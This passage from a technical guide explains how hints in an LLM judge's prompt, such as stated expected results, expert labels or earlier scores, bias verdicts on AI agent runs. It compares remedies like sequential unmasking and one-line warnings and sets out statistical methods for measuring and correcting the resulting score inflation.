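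But the judge doesn't always need all the material. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, it kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors found) that it had with the full source. This suggests that a developer can cut a lot without much harm if the decisive parts remain. Those parts are harder to find in an agent's run than in a source document, because a single line among hundreds of steps may explain why thirteen dates are blank. The experiments used answers and summaries, not long agent transcripts, so they don't establish how much of a transcript a developer can safely remove.

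### Revealing information in stages

Some information is useful to the judge but can also suggest a verdict, such as an instruction that may have authorised the agent to delete a backup. Forensic scientists use sequential unmasking in similar situations. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, and must document any later change to that description.

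An LLM judge can follow the same order. It first receives the criterion and the evidence, and software saves its verdict. The judge then receives the withheld information and gives a second verdict. If it changes its verdict, it must name the evidence that justifies the change. The researcher keeps both verdicts.

The verdict to use depends on what the judge was told between the first and the second. If it was told that an expert had marked the run as a failure, the first verdict is the independent measurement. The second verdict applies the correct criterion if the judge was told that the operator had authorised the deletion, and comparing it with the first shows how much that information mattered.

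The same method could have helped in the study of the triangle animations, where the judge received each clip's script before it scored anything. The judge could first have scored how far a description credited the triangles with intentions, so that this score didn't depend on the script. It could then have received the script and scored how well the description fitted the clip.

A judge can also change its verdict just because it was asked a second time. To measure this, the researcher can ask for a second verdict on some runs without revealing anything. If 8% of verdicts change on those runs and 20% change after the reveal, the information probably accounts for about 12 of the 20 percentage points. The judge may also stick to its first answer to stay consistent, so a small number of changes doesn't prove that the information was unimportant.

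In the closest experiment to sequential unmasking, Tapwal and colleagues gave judges false labels for two summaries and then revealed the true ones. The experiment differed from sequential unmasking because the judges had false labels from the start. The study also tested Proof-Before-Preference, a method meant to make the first verdict more stable.

### Writing down the evidence first

Proof-Before-Preference splits the judge's work into three steps. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with a quotation or reference and giving no verdict. These notes are then final. In the second step, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes. In the third, it combines the scores into a verdict and uses the notes to justify that verdict.

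With Proof-Before-Preference, the five judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the reveal, compared with 76% to 85% for direct verdicts. The method also made them less sensitive to padding. When the researchers lengthened one summary without adding content, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 points for direct verdicts.

Tapwal and colleagues also had the judges reason through the four criteria before giving a verdict, but without fixing their notes first. Padding shifted these verdicts by 9 to 14 points, more than when the judges answered directly.

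The results may overstate how well the method works, because most of the tests used two summaries of equal quality. Without labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference called 82% to 94% of such pairs a tie, while judges that answered directly almost never did. A tie was the right answer, but a judge that nearly always answers "tie" also has few preferences for a label to change. The tests don't establish how well judges using the method recognize a real difference in quality. A judge of an agent's run usually has to choose between PASS and FAIL, so it can't call a tie.

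Proof-Before-Preference also doesn't blind the judge. The printed prompt for the evidence step includes each summary's label, so the judge could choose quotations that fit the label. A developer could fix this by withholding any disclosure until software has saved the judge's notes. For the migration, the judge would then record that thirteen dates are blank before learning that the agent "is expected to succeed".

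### Telling the judge to ignore the disclosure

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies that leave the disclosure in place. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and the false note about an expert's review:

- A warning added one line to the system prompt. It told the judge that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable, and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
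- A checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each one. The judge could pass the run only if it had evidence for all of them.
- A set of written guidelines, based on the judge's earlier runs, told it to verify claims, match evidence to every requirement and follow the literal wording of the task.
- A second pass without tools checked each FAIL verdict and overturned it if it didn't cite a specific failure.

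The last column in the table is a calculation, not a result from the paper. It assumes that 75% of the judge's verdicts were right without the note, which is close to Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in the main experiment.

| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Effect of the note on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 points |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −0.8 points |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | −7.3 points |
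| Guidelines | 8% | 13% | −2.8 points |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −4.8 points |

The one-line warning worked best. It lowered the rate of helpful flips (wrong to right) by more percentage points than the rate of harmful ones (right to wrong), which Brown and colleagues consider a serious drawback. But the judge started with three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so the warning still prevented more errors than it caused. The checklist made the note slightly more damaging than it was with no remedy, because it removed a third of the helpful flips but few of the harmful ones.

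The checklist probably failed because Sonnet 4.6's main problem was over-trust, not a lack of evidence. The second pass had no tools, so it could accept any specific defect, real or invented. It also did nothing about false passes.

The warning might do worse in ordinary use. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning and the guidelines knowing that the false note would cite an authority, so they call these results an optimistic bound. A developer who doesn't know which disclosure is in the prompt can't write such a specific warning. But some of the remaining 5% may be ordinary variation between repetitions, so the warning may have removed more of the bias than was measured.

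The 18% rate without a remedy is higher than Sonnet 4.6's overall rate of 11% in the main experiment. Weighting the five datasets equally would raise the 11% to about 17%, so a different weighting could explain most of the gap. The comparison between remedies is more informative than the 18% itself.

### Warnings against earlier scores and labels

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that a warning to the judge did not remove the effect of an earlier score. The test used GPT-4.1 and one summary about relativity. The warning told the judge to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and any information about revisions. A different prompt told it to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring.

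| Prompt | Mean score without prior score | Mean score with prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer affected the judge's result, but the presence of a prior score still lowered it by almost half a point. A developer who tested only whether high and low prior scores gave different results would have wrongly concluded that the warning worked.

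Both added instructions also raised the score when there was no earlier instruction to ignore. An added instruction can therefore change how strict the judge is in general, as well as how it responds to the disclosure. To see what the instruction does, the developer has to test it with and without the disclosure.

The warning helped more on the 441 marketing messages. The table shows how many messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly, with the two groups combined.

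| Prompt | Right without an earlier label | Right with a wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 215 | 175 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 |
| Step by step | 231 | 187 |

Wrong labels reduced the judge's correct answers by 40 with the ordinary prompt, 44 with the step-by-step prompt and 16 with the warning. With the warning, the whole loss came from messages the older classifier had got wrong, of which GPT-4.1 corrected 66 without the wrong label and 50 with it. On messages the classifier had got right, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label, although the interval for the difference ran from −5.0 to +4.6 points.

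Deleting the wrong label worked about as well as warning against it. The ordinary prompt without labels produced 215 correct answers, and the warning with labels produced 213. The warning helped a little even without labels, so a developer could both delete the labels and add the warning. In the relativity test, the warning added only about 6% to the number of tokens, compared with 18% for step-by-step reasoning.

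These results don't explain why the warning worked on the messages and on Sonnet 4.6's agent runs but not on the relativity summary. For the messages and agent runs, the judge chose between a few definite answers and could compare the disclosed answer with the evidence. Whether a summary deserves 4.0 or 4.5 is less definite, so a judge that tries to ignore the earlier score may have little else to base its decision on. The tests also used different judges and wordings, and one summary isn't enough to support a general rule.

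An instruction can also blind the judge by controlling what it reads. Betley and colleagues, for example, told judging agents which columns to load. Researchers can check the log to see whether a judge followed that kind of instruction, but the log doesn't record whether a judge ignored something it had already read.

### Whether a judge should know the context

Brown and colleagues oppose blinding because context can change a judge's verdict for the better, and a blinded judge loses those changes. They want remedies that stop the judge from simply deferring but preserve corrections based on evidence.

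*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recommends the opposite for earlier scores. It calls leaving out irrelevant metadata the direct safeguard where the workflow allows it. The disagreement is partly due to the type of information, since a judge can check a reviewer's claim about a missing row but an old score contains no fact to check. According to the study, earlier scores can sometimes help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy.

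The case for blinding is stronger for measurement, because a success rate or a comparison between two agents should depend on what the agents did. Even a judge that used a track record perfectly could miss a decline in performance, as an earlier example showed, and a verdict that includes the reviewer's opinion can't confirm that opinion. Better calibration would make single verdicts more accurate, but it wouldn't solve either problem.

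Context is more useful when somebody has to decide what to do about one run. A company about to switch to the migrated database wants the best answer available, so it would be foolish to ignore an engineer who has seen blank dates. The same applies to a developer looking for a known fault. The prompt can include the instruction "Check whether any dates are blank", which gives the judge something to investigate without stating that the fault is there. The share of runs in which a judge finds a fault after such a hint is not comparable with the share from a judge given no hint.

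Even for decisions about single runs, keeping the judge blind and combining its verdict with the context afterwards can be better. For example, a reviewer might be right on 90% of runs and a judge on 75%, with unrelated mistakes. If the judge sees the reviewer's verdict and responds to it at Sonnet 4.6's measured rates, its accuracy rises to about 80%. With the warning, it rises only to about 77%, because the warning also makes the judge discount a reliable reviewer.

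If the judge stays blind, the company can follow the reviewer whenever the two disagree and be right on 90% of runs. They would disagree on 30% of runs, and the reviewer would be wrong on a quarter of those. The company could re-examine only the runs where they disagree. The judge's blind verdict would already be on record, so the company could show it the reviewer's reasons and ask it to check them.

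## Measuring the distortion in an existing evaluation

If the judge prompt in a finished evaluation states the expected result, a researcher can measure how much that affected the score without running the agents again. The judge evaluates the saved transcripts under several versions of the prompt. Because the transcripts stay the same, a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the prompt.

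### Four prompts for the same transcripts

Suppose the original prompt includes the sentence "This agent was trained to complete such tasks and is expected to succeed." The researcher prepares three more versions. The blind prompt leaves the sentence out. The opposite prompt replaces it with "This agent was not trained to complete such tasks and is expected to fail." The neutral prompt replaces it with a sentence of the same length that gives no hint, such as "This transcript was exported from the archive and is stored as plain text."

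The researcher keeps the criterion, the transcripts, the judge model and its settings the same. If the judge has tools, the researcher also restores the agent's environment before each judgment, because the judge may have changed files during the previous one.

Here are invented results for 200 runs, each on a different task:

| Prompt | Runs passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 106 | 53% |
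| Blind | 84 | 42% |
| Neutral | 86 | 43% |
| Opposite | 66 | 33% |

The inflation is the original score minus the blind score, which is 11 points. The neutral prompt lets us split it into two parts. Adding a sentence of that length raised the score by 1 point (neutral minus blind), and the content of the original sentence raised it by another 10 (original minus neutral).

The opposite prompt shows whether the judge follows the direction of the disclosure. Here it does, since a prediction of success raised the score and a prediction of failure lowered it. If both had raised the score, the judge would be reacting to the mention of an expectation, whatever it was. The opposite prompt also helps when the blind judge already passes, say, 98% of runs, because a prediction of success can't raise that score by much, but a prediction of failure could still show that the judge is easy to sway.

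The researcher should run the original prompt again alongside the other three, and shuffle the requests for all four together. Running only the blind prompt and comparing it with the published score would save money, but the provider may have updated the judge model since publication. When Li sent old patches to the same judges again, some verdicts changed, and Li couldn't separate random variation from changes at the provider.

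If the original prompt contains several disclosures, the blind prompt should omit them all. The researcher can then add them back one at a time to find out which one matters.

### Why each run needs several judgments

A judge may change its verdict on a doubtful run even when the prompt stays the same. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on the MT-Bench questions gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. This noise usually affects an average less than a single verdict. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had its judge score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the typical gap between adjacent models in its ranking was about as small.

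Taking the majority of three verdicts, as Brown and colleagues did, removes some of the noise. If a judge passes a run 80% of the time, two single verdicts will disagree 32% of the time, but two majorities of three only 19%. More repetitions reduce the noise further, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses measured flip rates to recommend how many a study needs.

The researcher can measure the remaining noise by judging every run six times with the blind prompt and comparing the majority of the first three verdicts with the majority of the last three. Suppose the two majorities differ on 6 of the 200 runs, 3 in each direction. If telling the judge the expected result also changes only 6 verdicts, it has no visible effect beyond noise.

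Running the judge repeatedly can't remove bias, because a judge that follows the expected result it was told every time is perfectly consistent. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people.

### Which verdicts changed

Suppose a verifier shows that 80 of the 200 runs were real successes and 120 were real failures.

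| | Real successes (80) | Real failures (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the blind prompt | 72 | 12 |
| Passed with the original prompt | 76 | 30 |
| Changed from FAIL to PASS | 5 | 20 |
| Changed from PASS to FAIL | 1 | 2 |

The original prompt changed 28 verdicts, 25 from FAIL to PASS and 3 from PASS to FAIL. The blind judge was correct on 180 runs, passing 72 successes and rejecting 108 failures. The disclosure made 21 of these correct verdicts wrong, a harmful flip rate of 12%. It also corrected 7 of the blind judge's 20 wrong verdicts, a helpful flip rate of 35%. Correct verdicts fell from 180 to 166.

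McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the shift. If the disclosure had no effect, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, so the 28 changes should split roughly in half. The 172 unchanged verdicts don't enter the statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(25-3)^2}{25+3} \approx 17.3$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the shift is about 6 to 16 points. Treating the two sets of verdicts as separate samples would have widened it to about 1 to 21 points. Pairing the verdicts narrows the interval because it compares verdicts on the same run, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between runs.

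The same test also works on the successes and failures separately. Among the failures, 20 verdicts changed to PASS and 2 to FAIL, which is strong evidence that the disclosure raised the false-pass rate. Among the successes, 5 changed to PASS and 1 to FAIL. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so the evidence that the disclosure also raised the true-pass rate is weak.

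A nonsignificant shift doesn't establish that the disclosure was harmless. Li estimates that the smallest effect a comparison would usually detect is 2.8 times the comparison's standard error. In this example, the standard error is 2.5 points, so 200 runs would often miss a shift of less than about 7 points.

### Several runs of the same task

The calculation above assumes that each run is on a different task. Benchmarks often have an agent attempt each task several times, and whatever makes a task hard to judge tends to affect all of those attempts. If the criterion for a task is vague, the disclosure may change the verdict on every attempt at it.

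If the 200 runs were five attempts at each of 40 tasks, then in the worst case the 25 changes to PASS came from all five attempts at five tasks, and the 3 changes to FAIL came from one other task. The researcher then has six changed tasks, split five to one, instead of 28 separate pieces of evidence. That split is quite likely by chance, but McNemar's test on the 200 runs would still give a statistic of 17.3.

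The solution is to resample whole tasks. A program draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the shift using the verdicts under both prompts for all five runs of each drawn task. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the calculated shifts form the confidence interval. In the worst case, that interval extends from about 0 to 22 points instead of 6 to 16.

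Repeated judgments of the same run also need to be grouped in the analysis, because judging each of the 200 runs three times doesn't produce 600 independent results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* resamples its 20 texts for the same reason.

### Comparing two agents

For a comparison of two agents, the inflation is the difference between their scores under the original prompts minus the difference under the blind prompt:

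$$I = (r_B - r_A)_{\text{original}} - (r_B - r_A)_{\text{blind}}$$

In the earlier example where only agent B's prompt contained the disclosure, A scored 50% and B scored 53%. With the blind prompt, A still scores 50%, but B scores 42%. B goes from 3 points ahead of A to 8 points behind, so the disclosure inflated B's score by 11 points.

To get a confidence interval for the inflation, the researcher again resamples tasks, keeping both agents' verdicts under both prompts together for each task. Finding that B's lead was significant with the original prompt but not with the blind one isn't enough to establish inflation. A lead of 6 points could be just above the threshold and a lead of 5 just below it, even though the inflation was only 1 point.

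### Correcting the score

The researcher may also want to know the agent's true success rate. The formula for the reported rate can be solved for it:

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

With the original prompt, the judge passed 53% of runs, with a true-pass rate of 0.95 and a false-pass rate of 0.25. The formula gives (0.53 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 40%. With the blind prompt, it gives (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), also 40%. The formula corrects either score if the error rates were measured with the same prompt as the score.

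A researcher might have measured the judge's accuracy with a clean prompt and then used a different prompt in the evaluation. Applying the blind judge's error rates to the original score gives (0.53 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 54%, which is slightly worse than no correction. The formula removes too few false passes and then divides by 0.80, which increases the 11 points of inflation to almost 14. Using two prompts breaks the condition, stated by Lee and colleagues, that the judge must behave the same way on the labelled runs and on the runs being scored. Meeting that condition normally requires the same model and prompt.

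The formula is useful when only some runs have a trustworthy label. If a verifier has checked all 200 runs, the researcher already knows that 80 succeeded and doesn't need the formula.

### When there is no verifier

Without a verifier, people can label just the 28 runs where the verdict changed. They would find 21 harmful flips and 7 helpful ones, which is enough to calculate that accuracy fell by 14 runs, or 7 points. The researcher should mix in some unchanged runs so that the labellers can't tell which verdicts changed. The labellers must also not see the disclosure, or it may bias their labels in the same way as the judge's verdicts.

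Estimating the true success rate takes a random sample. Say people label 100 more runs by the same agent, and 40 of them turn out to be successes. The judge also scores these runs with the prompt under study, which gives estimates of $s$ and $f$. Those estimates are uncertain, and Lee and colleagues include this in the variance of the corrected score:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

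Here $n$ is the number of runs with only a judge's verdict, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled successes and failures. Dividing by $(s-f)^2$ makes the correction very imprecise when the judge separates successes from failures poorly.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't divide by $s-f$. Its simplest version subtracts the judge's pass rate from people's pass rate on the labelled runs, then adds the difference to the judge's pass rate on the other runs. If people pass 40% of the labelled runs and the judge passes 53%, the difference is −13 points, so a judge pass rate of 53% on the other runs is corrected to 40%. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for each method in this example.

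| Method | Original prompt | Blind prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±14 points | ±11 points |
| Average gap | ±10 points | ±9 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | ±10 points | ±10 points |

The judge adds little here, and the correction formula is less precise than ignoring the judge. The judge becomes more useful when it scores many more runs than people can label. With 2,000 judged runs and the blind prompt, the margins fall to about ±8 and ±7 points. Lee and colleagues found that real judges often aren't accurate enough for the correction to help. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, none of their seven judges would have improved on human labels alone, even with unlimited judged answers.

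They still prefer the correction formula because, when the labelled runs have a different success rate from the others, the formula remains valid but the average gap can be wrong. Fiedler finds in simulations that the correction breaks down sooner when the judge is weak. For an audit of finished runs, the average gap seems the better choice, because the researcher can label a random sample of those runs, and the success rates then differ only by chance.

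With very few labels, the estimates of $s$ and $f$ can be far off. Shen and colleagues restrict both rates to a plausible range based on the labelled data and estimate them together with the agent's failure rate. This adds a small bias but lowers random error, and it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the data into groups.

Human labels and verifiers can both be wrong. Two experts who labelled the same 84 web-agent runs in Li's data agreed on 89.3% of them. Li also used GPT-5.5 to review 175 patches that failed the SWE-bench tests but that most judges accepted, and its reviews contradicted the test result for 23% of them. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, but some flips that look harmful may be correct verdicts on work that the tests wrongly rejected.

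### Judge error changes with the agent

In Li's data, judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from stronger coding agents. On the same issues, the false-pass rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the judge, for the stronger half of 35 agents than for the weaker half. Eight agents built on a different framework, OpenHands, showed the same pattern.

The reason isn't clear. A stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot, but these agents also differed in other ways, and both groups worked on the same 250 issues.

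This makes it risky to reuse old error rates. For 20 pairs of successive agent versions and three judges, Li corrected each new version's score using the judge's error rates on the old version. The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Random error in the estimated rates explains some but not most of this increase. In simulations where the judge's errors didn't depend on the agent, the same correction increased the error by a factor of 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

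Fiedler recommends calculating $s-f$ separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its $s-f$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B, so a shared correction would have been indefensible. On maths questions, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, and the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as a minimum requirement for sharing error rates, since a small sample can hide a real difference.

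A blind prompt doesn't remove these differences in judge error. In one of Li's pairs, the tests showed that a new configuration of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a solve rate 0.4 points lower than the old one. Two judges that weren't told the expected result put the new configuration 8.0 and 9.6 points ahead.

Li recommends checking a comparison directly by getting trustworthy labels for both versions on a random sample of tasks. The judge's verdicts can make this check a little more precise, but they replace few labels. In one of Li's examples, detecting a 5-point difference on a benchmark of 300 tasks requires labeling both versions on about 217 tasks without a judge and 202 with one.

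### What to report

A reader can't recalculate any of this from a success rate alone. A report that relies on an LLM judge should include:

- The full judge prompt as the judge received it, with every field filled in, for at least one run from each condition.
- The judge model's exact version, its settings, the dates of the judgments and the number of repetitions per run.
- The scores with the original and the blind prompt, and the shift between them with a confidence interval based on whole tasks.
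- The number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and how many changed when the judge received the same prompt again.
- The harmful and helpful flips as counts with their denominators, such as 21 of 180 and 7 of 20, if a verifier or human labels exist.
- The true-pass and false-pass rates for each agent, with the number of labelled runs behind them and a description of what the labellers knew.

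The researcher should also publish the transcripts where possible, so that others can repeat the test with a different judge or remove a disclosure that the researcher missed.
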